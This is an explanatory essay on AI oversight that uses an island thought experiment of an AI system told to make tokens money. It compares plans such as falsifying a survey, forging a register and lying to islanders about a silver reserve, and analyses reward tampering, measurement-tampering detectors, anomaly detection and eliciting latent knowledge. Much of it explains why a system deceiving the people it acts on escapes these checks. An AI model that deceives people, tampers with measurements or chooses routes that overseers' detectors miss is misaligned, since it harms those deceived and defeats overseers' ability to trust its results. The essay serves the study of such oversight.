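The islanders hand over fish for the copy in both cases, so the two look alike from the outside. They differ in what the islanders would do if they learned where the copy came from. If they would refuse it, they still accept only tokens from the stock, but if they would keep using it, they accept the wider rule.

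The forgery is a problem for the view that behaviour makes something money, since an undetected copy buys as many fish as a real token. One possible answer is that the islanders follow a rule about tokens from the stock and mistakenly apply it to the copy. On that answer the forgery isn't money, but whether something is money then depends on the content of the rule as well as on the trade.

### The silver story and the acceptance it produces

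The Pharaoh had his powers even though the belief behind them was false. Flynn adds that people must hold the belief. If people accept a man as king because they think God has anointed him, he can be king even if they are wrong, but not if they don't believe it.

The story about silver is likewise false, but the acceptance it produces is real. That acceptance is enough to make the tokens money because silver is only a reason the islanders accept them, not a condition for being money. If the islanders had instead agreed that a token is money only if its holder can exchange it for silver at the storehouse, the same lie would make them believe that tokens were money when they weren't, as a forgery does.

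If the islanders discovered the lie, the consequences would depend on the rule. If silver was a condition for being money, they would conclude that the tokens had never been money. If silver was only a reason to accept the tokens, the tokens were money all along and would remain money until fewer than 80 people accepted them. With 85 people accepting them, six would have to stop.

Flynn thinks that when a critical mass of people no longer believe the claim that justifies an institution, their continued acceptance of it becomes "precarious" but can last. She cites Václav Havel's description of Communist Czechoslovakia, where people generally knew that the official ideology was false but kept the system in force by following its rules. Similarly, an islander who learns that the storehouse is empty may go on taking tokens because his neighbours do. Exposing a lie therefore doesn't always undo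 the social fact it helped create.

### Being wrong about what others accept

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group are wrong about what the others think. Typically, most people privately reject a norm but follow it because each believes the others support it. Thomasson leaves open how individual acceptance adds up to collective acceptance. She notes that if a group can accept a principle without every member accepting it, a given member may not know what the principle is.

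Before any of the plans, 60 islanders accept tokens. A fisherman who trades mainly with those 60 might guess that 90 do, and conclude that the tokens are money. All 100 islanders could make the same mistake, so a whole community can be wrong about whether its tokens are money. Although Thomasson shows that people can't be wrong about whether a condition they collectively accept is sufficient, they can still be wrong about whether enough of them accept it.

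One islander's belief about how many of the other 99 accept the tokens does not change how many do. His own acceptance decides whether the tokens are money only when exactly 79 others accept them. If the system shows a false survey result to him alone, it deceives him in the ordinary way, but if it shows the result to everyone, it may make the result true by changing how many people accept the tokens.

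### Rulings that report a fact and create one

Some judgments are supposed to get a fact right and also create a status. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared judges with the scorer of a game, and *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) develops the comparison. Whatever score the scorer announces counts as the score while play goes on, but the game still has a scoring rule, which he has a duty to apply as well as he can. The players can't challenge his rulings, so the rulings are final, but they are still fallible because the rule gives people reasons to criticise them. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which no ruling could be mistaken because the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply.

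Searle describes an umpire's call as an assertion with the force of a declaration. The umpire claims that the batter is out and, by claiming it, makes it true. Searle says institutions need such rulings so that arguments can end and the next steps can follow.

The legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter noticed a paradox in this account. Suppose a judge finds a man guilty who is not guilty according to the law. If the verdict makes him guilty, the judge's false statement becomes true. The 1998 paper avoids the paradox by separating two discussions. The verdict settles the dispute between the parties, and in that dispute the man counts as guilty. In the discussion between the judge and anyone who questions the verdict, the judge claims that the man is guilty according to the law, and that claim is false. This is a reason to overturn the verdict, but the verdict stands until a court does so.

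The philosopher Ásta gives a more general account of statuses like these, which she calls conferred properties. Mason explains them as properties that things have because of people's attitudes towards them. The people who confer a status are usually trying to track some other feature, which Ásta calls the base property. An umpire who calls a strike, for example, is trying to track the path of the ball. Something can have the status without the base property, as long as the people conferring the status take the base property to be present. This can also happen without an official. If a group defers to people it takes to be tall, a short man who passes for tall in thick-soled shoes gets real deference.

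A system can therefore tamper with the evidence for the base property or with the record of the status. Suppose someone tells it to get a burglary suspect convicted, and it plants his fingerprints at the scene. If the court convicts him, a register that lists him as convicted is accurate, even though he did not break in. If the system instead adds a conviction to the register, the register is wrong, because no court has convicted him.

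| Judgment | Separate fact it should track | Status it creates | Evidence of the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike call | Path of the ball | Strike | Scoreboard |
| Residence decision | Whether the applicant meets the legal conditions | Permanent resident | Immigration register |
| Guilty verdict | Whether the accused broke the law | Convicted | Court register |
| Acceptance of tokens | None | Money | Survey |

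Whether the planted fingerprints make the system fail depends on its task. If the task was to convict whoever broke in, the system has corrupted a verdict that was supposed to identify the burglar. If the task was only to get this man convicted, the system has succeeded, though it did so by corrupting the evidence of who broke in. The person who set the task probably wanted the burglar convicted, but a badly worded instruction would hide the difference between the two tasks.

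The law doesn't always settle how a judge should rule. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart thought the law has gaps, which judges fill by using a limited power to create law. A ruling that fills a gap has less existing law to get wrong, although Hart denied that this turns judging into scorer's discretion.

The islanders' position is much closer to scorer's discretion. No rule requires their acceptance to match any other fact, so when 80 of them accept the tokens, they may have bad reasons, but they can't be wrong that the tokens are money. A court that learns fingerprints were planted can set the verdict aside and say it was mistaken when the judge gave it. Islanders who learn that the storehouse is empty have a reason to stop accepting tokens, but they have no rule under which the tokens weren't money before.

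## The difference in a causal diagram and in numbers

The false-survey plan and the false-story plan both earn the system a reward of 1, but through different causal paths. Researchers trace such paths with causal influence diagrams, which combine cause-and-effect graphs with influence diagrams, a tool for setting out decisions.

### How the diagrams work

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that can't form a loop. Each node stands for a variable, which is anything that can take different values, such as the number of bacteria in a litre of water. A square decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a diamond-shaped utility node for what it tries to maximise, and a round chance node for anything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may influence another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the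 variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

The decision at the town's water plant might be how much chlorine to add. Arrows would lead from the chlorine to the bacteria, from the bacteria to the probe's reading, and from the reading to the reward. A route like this, which follows each arrow from tail to head, is called a directed path.

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Because influence runs only along the arrows, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The system can't have an instrumental goal to change the rain, which may wash bacteria into the river and lower the plant's reward, because chlorine doesn't affect the rain. It also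 can't have an instrumental goal to change the water's taste, because the taste doesn't affect the reward, even though chlorine affects the taste. A diagram in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) includes a variable like taste, which the agent has no incentive to control because it doesn't influence the reward.

The rule can exclude goals but can't establish them, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The actual dependence could be zero.

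Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define this idea precisely in *Agent Incentives*. An agent's best plan works at least partly through a variable X if its expected utility would change were X to take the value it would have had under some other decision, while the plan kept all its other effects. If this is true of every optimal plan, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

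One of its examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so her opinions lie on a causal path from the posts to the reward. The system may earn more reward by showing her posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

### Around the fact and through it

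The diagram for tampering with a reward function's input contains a path of this form:

action → observation function → observation → reward.

The observation function describes how the observation depends on the state of the world. Under the false-survey plan, the system changes this function, which changes the survey result and then the reward. The number of islanders who accept the tokens also has an arrow to the survey result, but the path from the system's action to the reward does not pass through that number. The path is even shorter under the register plan, where the action changes the register directly.

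The same separation appears in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), where an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. At one point the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on, whatever the actual wind. In the paper's diagram, sunshine affects the station's measurements but has no arrow to the system's training reward, because the developers can't observe the sunshine themselves. The island's reward likewise depends on the tokens only through the survey.

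The false-story plan takes a different path:

action → beliefs about silver → acceptance → survey result → reward.

Here "acceptance" stands for both the number of islanders who accept the tokens and whether the tokens are money, because the first determines the second. The system was told to make the tokens money, and the path to the reward runs through that fact.

An overseer may want to detect any reward that the system gained other than by changing that fact. For each plan, she can ask what the reward would have been if 60 islanders had still accepted the tokens and all the plan's other effects had been the same.

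| Plan | Reward | Reward if acceptance had stayed at 60 | Did the reward bypass the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-survey | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Register | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| False-story | 1 | 0 | No |
| No-lie | 1 | 0 | No |
| Real-reserve | 1 | 0 | No |

The false-story plan passes the test. Under this plan, the system leaves the survey and the register alone, so it can change the reward only by changing acceptance. With acceptance fixed at 60, the survey and the register receive the same inputs as they would if the system had told no story. No refinement of the test could change this result, because the whole reward came through the fact.

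The lie does corrupt the islanders' evidence about silver, but this happens upstream of everything the overseer is checking.

Strictly speaking, a system that could carry out any of these plans would have no instrumental control incentive on either acceptance or the survey's accuracy. The definition requires every optimal plan to work through the variable, and for each variable, the system has a plan that earns 1 without affecting it. The diagram shows which routes exist, but not which one the system will take. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges the related limit that its method can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

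The paper's remedy for the recommender shows how the two tasks differ. The recommender's designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing her opinions would then not increase its reward, but it would still have reason to find posts she likes. On the island, the system can make the tokens money only by changing the islanders' attitudes. If their original attitudes determined its reward, the count would be 60 and the reward would be 0 whatever it did. The recommender's designers want posts that suit the user as she is, whereas anyone who wants the tokens to be money wants at least 20 islanders to change.

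### Two thousand islands

The difference also affects how much the overseer can learn from a survey. Suppose there are 2,000 islands like the first one, each with its own tokens. On each island in one half, 85 people accept the tokens, and on each island in the other half, 60 do. A survey result is "good" if it reports that at least 80 people accept them. The survey classifies an island correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether or not its tokens are money.

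Without any AI system, 950 of the 1,000 islands with money get a good survey, and so do 50 of the 1,000 islands without it. Of the 1,000 islands with a good survey, 950 have money, so if the overseer sees a good survey, the chance that the tokens are money is 0.95.

Under the false-survey plan, every island gets a good survey but only half have money, so the chance that an island with a good survey has money falls to 0.50. The overseer now learns nothing from reading the survey.

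Suppose the false-story plan succeeds on 90 per cent of the islands where 60 people accepted the tokens, raising the number who accept them to 85. Then 1,900 islands have money and 100 don't. Good surveys come from 95 per cent of the 1,900, which is 1,805 islands, and from 5 per cent of the 100, which is 5. If an island has a good survey, the chance that its tokens are money is 1,805 out of 1,810, or about 0.997.

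| | Money, good survey | Money, bad survey | No money, good survey | No money, bad survey | Chance of money given a good survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0.95 |
| False-survey | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| False-story | 1,805 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.997 |
| Real-reserve | 1,805 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.997 |

Odds make the reason clearer. An honest survey is 19 times as likely to come out good on an island with money as on an island without it, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. Before any plan, the odds that an island has money are 1 to 1, and a good result on an honest survey raises them to 19 to 1. Falsifying the surveys lowers that factor from 19 to 1, so a good result leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The false story leaves the factor at 19 but causes more islands to have money, which raises the odds before the survey to 19 to 1. A good result then raises them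 to 361 to 1.

An overseer who tracked only how often good surveys were right would see the lie as an improvement. This would be true even of a less persuasive lie. If the lie convinced only half of the islands without money, the chance that a good survey was right would be about 0.983, still higher than with no AI system.

The bad surveys might worry her. Without an AI system, 95 per cent of the islands with a bad survey have no money, but under the false-story plan only half of them do, 95 out of 190. The survey itself hasn't changed, but so few islands now lack money that mistaken bad results from the many islands with money are as common as correct ones.

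This doesn't expose the lie, though, because a real reserve with the same success rate produces the same numbers. Correlations, error rates and any other statistic of the fact and the survey are calculated from the four counts in the table, which are the same for both plans. Neither surveying more islands nor using a perfect survey would distinguish the plans.

The match depends on giving both plans the same success rate at the time of the survey. A real reserve might convince more people, or convince them for longer, since anyone who tried to exchange tokens at an empty storehouse would get no silver. Surveys repeated over several years might therefore differ between the plans. But they would measure how long acceptance lasts, which is only loosely related to honesty, because acceptance based on a lie that nobody checks can last longer than acceptance based on a real reserve that thieves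 later empty.

A third variable, whether an island's storehouse holds silver, distinguishes the plans. None of the 900 islands that the system won over has silver under the false-story plan, and all of them do under the real-reserve plan. But somebody has to think to check the storehouses, and neither the task nor the reward gives them a reason to.

### What joins acceptance to money

A more careful diagram would have separate nodes for the number of islanders who accept the tokens and for the tokens' status as money. It would then have to show how the two are related, and an ordinary causal arrow doesn't fit.

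Causal modellers usually explain such arrows in terms of interventions. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher of science Woodward says that one variable causes another when some possible intervention that changes the first is regularly accompanied by a change in the second. He adds that the variables must be "distinct in the right way". A common way to spell this out is independent fixability, which requires that each variable could be set to any of its values, whatever the value of the other.

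Bacteria and the probe's reading meet this requirement. All four combinations of clean or dirty water and a high or low reading are possible, if only because somebody might put a rag over the probe or knock it out of adjustment. Acceptance and money don't meet it. While 85 islanders accept the tokens, nobody can stop the tokens from being money, and while 60 accept them, nobody can make them money.

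Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* examines a similar problem in biology. A mimosa plant moves its leaves when somebody touches it, and the release of potassium ions in certain cells is part of that movement. Under the philosopher Carl Craver's account, the ions' release belongs to the mechanism if experimenters can change the movement by intervening on the ions and change the ions by intervening on the movement. But a clean intervention on the movement would have to affect the ions only through the movement, and touching the plant affects both by separate routes. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that anything that changes the movement also affects some of its parts by a separate route, because the movement can't change unless some of its parts change too. Clean interventions on the movement are therefore impossible, and Craver's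 account would imply that the ions are not part of the mechanism.

The same goes for the tokens. Nobody can first turn them into money and thereby change how many people accept them, because anything that turns them into money also changes that number.

Several repairs are available, and each has a drawback. Bert Leuridan accepts that a whole and its parts cause each other, but the arrows would then form a loop, which a causal influence diagram doesn't allow. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention to let it directly change a part on which the whole depends. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that under his amended definitions the parts cause the whole, which most philosophers in this debate deny. They prefer to require that a cause change strictly before its effect. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich answer the charge that Craver's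 account confuses causation with constitution, but they acknowledge problems with the account and revise it.

The time requirement gives sensible results in the island case. The tokens become money at the same moment the eightieth islander accepts them, so acceptance doesn't cause their status. The system tells its lie before the islanders change their minds, so the lie can be a cause of their acceptance. If ten more people accept the tokens the following week because they hear that the tokens are money, that is ordinary causation as well.

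### An arrow that isn't causal

Another option is to keep the arrow and change what it means. According to *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, a set of comments on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, he proposes to treat grounding with the structural equations that researchers use for causation. A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the island, let N be the number of people who accept the tokens, and let M be 1 if the tokens are money and 0 if they aren't. Then

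M = 1 if N ≥ 80, and M = 0 otherwise.

This gives the right answer for all five plans but goes wrong when somebody intervenes on M. In a causal model, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the variables before it unchanged. Setting M to 1 while N is 60 would describe an island where the tokens are money although only 60 people accept them, which the example rules out.

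One objection in the comments on Schaffer is that structural equations don't transfer smoothly from causation to grounding. *Running Causation Aground* (Andersen 2023) argues that forcing causal models to fit grounding also distorts the features that make them useful for causation. The impossible island partly supports this, because much of a causal model's usefulness comes from being able to set one variable while leaving its causes alone. The equation is harmless as long as nobody uses it for that kind of intervention.

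The formalism in *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) avoids the false arrow. A standard causal model can't represent both causal and non-causal relationships among the same variables, so the paper adds the non-causal ones as constraints. On the island, a constraint would allow only combinations in which N is at least 80 and M is 1, or N is below 80 and M is 0. The silver story would still have a causal arrow to acceptance.

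The choice affects what the overseer's path test finds.

| How the diagram treats acceptance and money | Does the path to the reward run through "money"? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One node for both | Yes | It can't represent a dispute about whether acceptance is enough |
| Acceptance → money → survey | Yes | It allows an intervention that describes an impossible island |
| Acceptance → money, and separately acceptance → survey | No | It implies that the system has no instrumental goal to make the tokens money |
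| A constraint and no arrow | Only if the test treats the two variables as one | The path rule covers arrows, not constraints |

If the diagram made money a side branch, the overseer's test would no longer distinguish tampering from doing the job. Someone might draw it that way because the survey counts people and doesn't inspect the tokens' status. The overseer could then hold the tokens' status at "not money" and let acceptance rise to 85. The survey would still come out good and the reward would be 1, so the false-story plan would fail her test. But the real-reserve plan would fail too, and so would the most honest argument for using tokens.

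It would also depend on an impossible case, in which 85 people accept the tokens but the tokens still aren't money. What philosophers call causal exclusion arguments involve a similar move. Someone might argue, for example, that brain states already explain a person's behaviour, so her beliefs don't cause it. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that these arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when one thing depends on another as beliefs depend on brain states. The overseer should therefore hold both acceptance and the tokens' status fixed, or neither.

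Woodward's work on levels gives a further reason to include the tokens' being money on the causal path to the reward. Many arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature, and he counts temperature as a cause of something only if nearly all of those arrangements would have the same effect on it. Likewise, any 80 or more islanders can make the tokens money. The reward is 1 whichever islanders they are and whether there are 80 or 100 of them, although the survey's exact count varies with their number. The tokens' being money therefore has a uniform effect on the reward.

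Philosophers may never agree on which diagram is right, but choosing between them doesn't help the overseer catch the lie. The false-story and real-reserve plans change the attitudes of the same number of islanders, and neither tampers with the survey, so an overseer who uses any of these diagrams to clear one plan must also clear the other.

### The hedonist's wirehead

A human with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre is an intermediate case. Everitt and colleagues note that electrodes used to treat mental illness have had effects in people similar to those in the rats, and that some drugs also increase pleasure directly. The electrode's current bypasses the usual sources of pleasure, such as food and company, much as the register plan bypasses the islanders.

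Whether the electrode also bypasses the fact that matters depends on what is valued. Suppose a woman values pleasure because it usually means that the rest of her life is going well, for example that she is eating properly and has friends. Her pleasure is then a signal, and the electrode makes the signal look good whatever her life is like. A hedonist holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so for him the electrode produces the valued thing. If he applied the overseer's test and held her pleasure at its earlier level, the current would achieve nothing that he values. The two views share the same causal diagram but differ on which node is the goal.

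Unlike the tokens' status, her pleasure doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance. She would feel it even if nobody else knew about the electrode, and she can go on feeling it while knowing exactly where it comes from. But the islanders might stop accepting the tokens if they visited the storehouse.

Even for a hedonist, a signal of pleasure can be corrupted. If a clinic asks the woman to rate how pleasant her day was and a machine changes her answer from 3 to 10, her day was no more pleasant. Likewise, the 1 that the system writes in its register adds no pleasure, unless there is some reason to think that a feeling comes with the number. A hedonist can also object to the electrode itself if it leaves less pleasure overall, as when a rat starves at the button and loses all the pleasure it would have had later.

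## Why detectors of measurement tampering find nothing wrong

An overseer who has only counts of good and bad surveys can't tell the false story from the real reserve. Researchers have built detectors that use more than counts. Some compare several measurements of one outcome, and others look inside an AI model for signs that a measurement is false. Even a perfect detector of either kind should find nothing wrong with the false-story plan, because the plan falsifies no measurement.

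### Real positives and fake positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers an overseer with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. When every measurement is positive, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The detector is meant to tell the two apart.

A measurement tampering detector learns from two sets of examples. The trusted set contains easy cases, which the overseers understand well enough to be sure that the measurements match the truth. The untrusted set contains harder and more varied cases. Some of these are fake positives, but nobody knows which, so the detector never sees a case labelled as tampering.

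Each case in one of the paper's datasets is a short program that puts a diamond in a vault (represented as an object in a list), then runs code for a robber and code for a protector. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and altered code supplies the right shine and description.

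Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. They also train a model on the true answers, which an overseer wouldn't have, to see how high a score is possible.

Their detectors start from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. The hope is that the model has to work out whether the diamond is there in order to predict what the checks will show. Most of the techniques then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input:

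- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate cases where the measurements disagree from trusted cases. Disagreement suggests a botched attempt, and a successful attempt may look similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing trains it to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives are stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure deletes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set with what is left.

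A fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself. It leaves some untrusted cases out of the training for the overall verdict, so the model is less likely to base that verdict on signs of tampering.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
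| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text shows signs of each edit | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling |
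| Function correctness | A program is correct | Whether it passes each test | No technique beat the baselines |

The paper describes the four techniques as close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset in one place and well short of it in another. It is unclear why the techniques did badly on the last two datasets. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in either dataset, which makes both less realistic. None of the data came from a system trying to evade detection, and the researchers expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to how the techniques would perform on the systems of 2026.

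### Detectors since 2023

In later experiments on a related problem, the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answered accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and used an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". A simple detector that had seen only normal behaviour told the two behaviours apart with an average AUROC of 0.95, but this result turned out to be fragile.

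Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were picking up the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with sixteen names of each kind and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen. Detection got worse or stayed the same on nearly every dataset in their comparison, and in many cases it got much worse. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test data did somewhat better than those with only trusted data, but an overseer who has to catch bad behaviour the first time has only trusted data. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On questions other than arithmetic, average scores for one of the two models stayed below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

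*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method for ordinary data, rather than for AI oversight, that separates two faults a detector might confuse. In a measurement anomaly only the recorded value is wrong, while in a mechanistic anomaly the process that produces the value has changed. An odd pressure reading in a factory could be either. If the pressure itself has changed, whatever depends on it should change too, whereas a faulty gauge affects only its own reading. Data can't separate the two faults when nothing else depends on the variable and both produce the same range of odd values.

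Acceptance of tokens has many effects on the island. If 85 people accept them, fish and rope should change hands for tokens at 85 people's stalls. Under the false-survey plan, the survey result jumps without a matching rise in trade, which points to a measurement anomaly. Under the false-story plan, both the survey result and trade rise, and the method would correctly attribute the jump to a real change in the islanders' behaviour. It would reach the same result for the real reserve.

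### The correct label for the false story

By Roger and colleagues' definitions, the false-story plan is a real positive. The outcome is that the tokens are money, and they are.

Their generated stories include a close parallel. In some of the hard cases, the AI makes its profit by hacking, identity theft or forgery. The researchers included these plans to make the task harder, because they sound like tampering. But if the company's account really contains enough money at the deadline, the auditor's findings are accurate and the case is a real positive, even if the AI stole the money. A detector that flagged the case would score lower, even though the theft should worry the company.

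A dirtiness probe might still flag the silver story if the trusted set contained nothing like it. That would be a lucky error, and the probe might wrongly flag a real reserve too.

Manipulating attitudes also lacks the features that make tampering detectable. Roger and colleagues argue that a poorly executed attempt to tamper tends to leave inconsistent measurements, as when an AI hacks one of two cameras, while a poorly executed attempt to do the job tends to leave measurements that consistently show failure. If the system falsifies only one of the island's two surveys, the results are 85 and 60, and the overseer knows that something is wrong. If the system instead tells its story badly and wins over 12 islanders rather than 25, then 72 people accept tokens, both surveys give 72, and the plan looks like honest work that fell short.

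A badly told lie can leave other traces. Somebody may walk to the far shore, find the storehouse empty and complain. But the complaint is evidence about the silver, and a detector that compares measurements of acceptance never receives it.

### More sensors, and hidden ones

A natural response to tampering is to add sensors, or to keep some secret so that the system doesn't prepare for them. In a vault, a hidden camera might show an empty shelf while the known cameras show a diamond.

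Hidden sensors can fail against a capable system, which may notice them or guess their locations from the overseers' habits. An overseer could instead use a predictive model to estimate what a sensor would have shown where none exists, but the model was trained only on installed sensors, so its prediction may mean little. If the system looks for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, even an accurate prediction of what a camera there would have shown may be the tampered picture. An overseer could also ask another AI to design a test that would expose tampering after the fact, but the test itself may tamper with the sensors and create alarming evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong.

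These objections all concern tampering too thorough to detect. On the island, a second surveyor, a hidden observer at the market and a record of every sale would all correctly show 85 people accepting tokens. The system wouldn't need to know these sensors existed, since it has changed what they all measure.

The extra sensors are still worth having because they make the false-survey plan much harder. The system would have to falsify the second survey, deceive the observer and forge the sales records, all consistently. But the sensors don't make it any harder to lie to the islanders, so a system optimizing for a good result has more reason to lie to them instead of tampering.

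### A good reading for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a test that looks at why a reading is good. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a vault with cameras and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The test has two steps:

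1. On trusted examples, find the explanation, in terms of the model's own workings, for its predicting a diamond on camera.
2. On a new example where the model predicts a diamond on camera, check whether the same explanation applies.

Normally the camera's picture of the diamond is steady because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays just as steady, but that explanation no longer holds. ARC argues that it would fail even for an atom-perfect replica, because the atoms would be in place due to careful engineering rather than the diamond's ordinary stability. ARC also suggests that if a robber's action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define the action as not stealing it.

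On the island, the test's result depends on how much the "reason" includes. The survey is good because at least 80 people accept tokens, which is the normal reason and also makes the tokens money. But 25 of those people accept tokens because of a lie. Their acceptance is a little like the replica diamond, since it has the right form and an unusual history. The vault's owner may want her original diamond back, but acceptance with an unusual history still makes tokens money, at least on Searle's view that present attitudes settle the matter.

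### Tracing the reason further back

The overseer could insist on a longer explanation, asking at each step for the cause of what the previous answer described. Her trusted examples could be islands where tokens became money without any AI system, either because people learned of a real reserve or because they saw their neighbours trading.

| What the explanation has to include | False-story | No-lie | Real-reserve |
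|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 people accept tokens | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| They expect silver, or expect their neighbours to accept | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Real silver or real trades gave them that expectation | Abnormal | Normal | Normal |
| Nobody arranged what they saw in order to raise the number | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal |

Requiring the third line catches the lie but misses the no-lie plan, because every trade the system showed to the islanders really took place. The system's selection of those trades appears only at the fourth line, where the honest reserve is abnormal too.

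ARC recognises the last difficulty in its own example. If the trusted examples contain no robberies, the test may flag a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as a hacked camera. The proposed repair uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and traces the causes of both readings back until they meet. They meet at the fact that the diamond is safe if the AI defends it, but not if a robber tampers with the camera and the plate separately. A single sensor isn't enough, because nothing about it shows which point on the causal path matters.

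On the island, acceptance is the nearest common cause of the survey results and the market's sales records. The repair would therefore correctly raise no alarm about the real reserve, but it would also raise none about the false story. It lets the system reach the goal by any new route, including lying to the islanders.

A better set of trusted examples would have to cover the many ordinary origins of acceptance, including advertising, habit and accident. Under ARC's rule for messy cases, the test can still flag acceptance whose origin is ordinary but rare. The overseer picks a number ε, larger than the share of trusted examples that she fears had bad causes. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the examples might be the complete set of good ones, so the test flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

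Suppose she collects 1,000 cases of tokens becoming money. Habit explains 600 of them, honest advertising 290, a real reserve 95, a lie 10, and an accident 5, such as a storm washing away the shells people used to trade with. To flag the lies, she has to set ε above 0.01. But a set of reasons that leaves out accidents explains 99.5 per cent of the cases, so it qualifies, and the test also flags the next island where a storm makes tokens into money. If she lowers ε to 0.007, the test clears lies but still flags accidents. If exaggerated advertising were common enough to force ε up to 0.1, the test would also flag cases explained by a real reserve.

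The test measures how unusual an origin is, which is a poor substitute for how objectionable it is. In a region where people routinely lied about reserves, lies would be the normal reason people accept tokens. The overseer could remove cases involving such lies from the trusted set, but she would first have to find out how each group came to accept its tokens and decide which ways were legitimate. In the vault case, she only has to know that nobody touched the cameras.

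All this assumes that somebody can build the test. In a later status report, a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner". He also called the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem". But on the island, making people think that tokens are worth taking is also a way to turn the tokens into money.

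### When the system lies to the islanders and to the overseer

Detectors still help if the system falsifies the survey alongside its persuasion. Suppose the silver story persuades only 12 people, and the system makes up the shortfall by changing the survey result from 72 to 85. A recount gives 72 and the market records match it, so the reported 85 is a fake positive of the kind Roger and colleagues had in mind. The lie about silver goes undetected, but the overseer can find out that the tokens aren't money.

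The case is harder if the story persuades all 25 and, as a backup, the system has also rigged the survey to report 85. The recount now matches the survey, so extra sensors reveal nothing. ARC's test could in principle flag the rigging, because the survey's result no longer depends on how many people accept tokens. Roger and colleagues excluded cases like this from the data they used to score their detectors, dropping programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A detector that flags the survey is right that it was tampered with, even though the tokens are money. If the overseer then repairs the survey, it will correctly report 85, but the storehouse will still be empty.

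## What an honest answer reveals: eliciting latent knowledge

An overseer who can't find the lie by examining the survey could ask the system about it. A system that invented a storehouse full of silver presumably has accurate information about the silver, and an honest answer would let her learn the truth without walking to the far shore to check. Training a system to give such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for ARC, sets out the problem using a diamond in a vault. An honest answer about the diamond would expose a fake picture of it. But on the island, an honest answer exposes manipulation only if the overseer asks the right question.

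### The predictor and the reporter

The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it herself, so an AI system does it for her:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People, or a model trained on their judgements, rate the predicted footage.
3. The system searches for the actions with the best-rated footage and carries them out.

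The search may select actions that swap the diamond for a fake, because the footage would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without taking the swap into account, and in this sense it "knows" about the swap. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the predictor has it.

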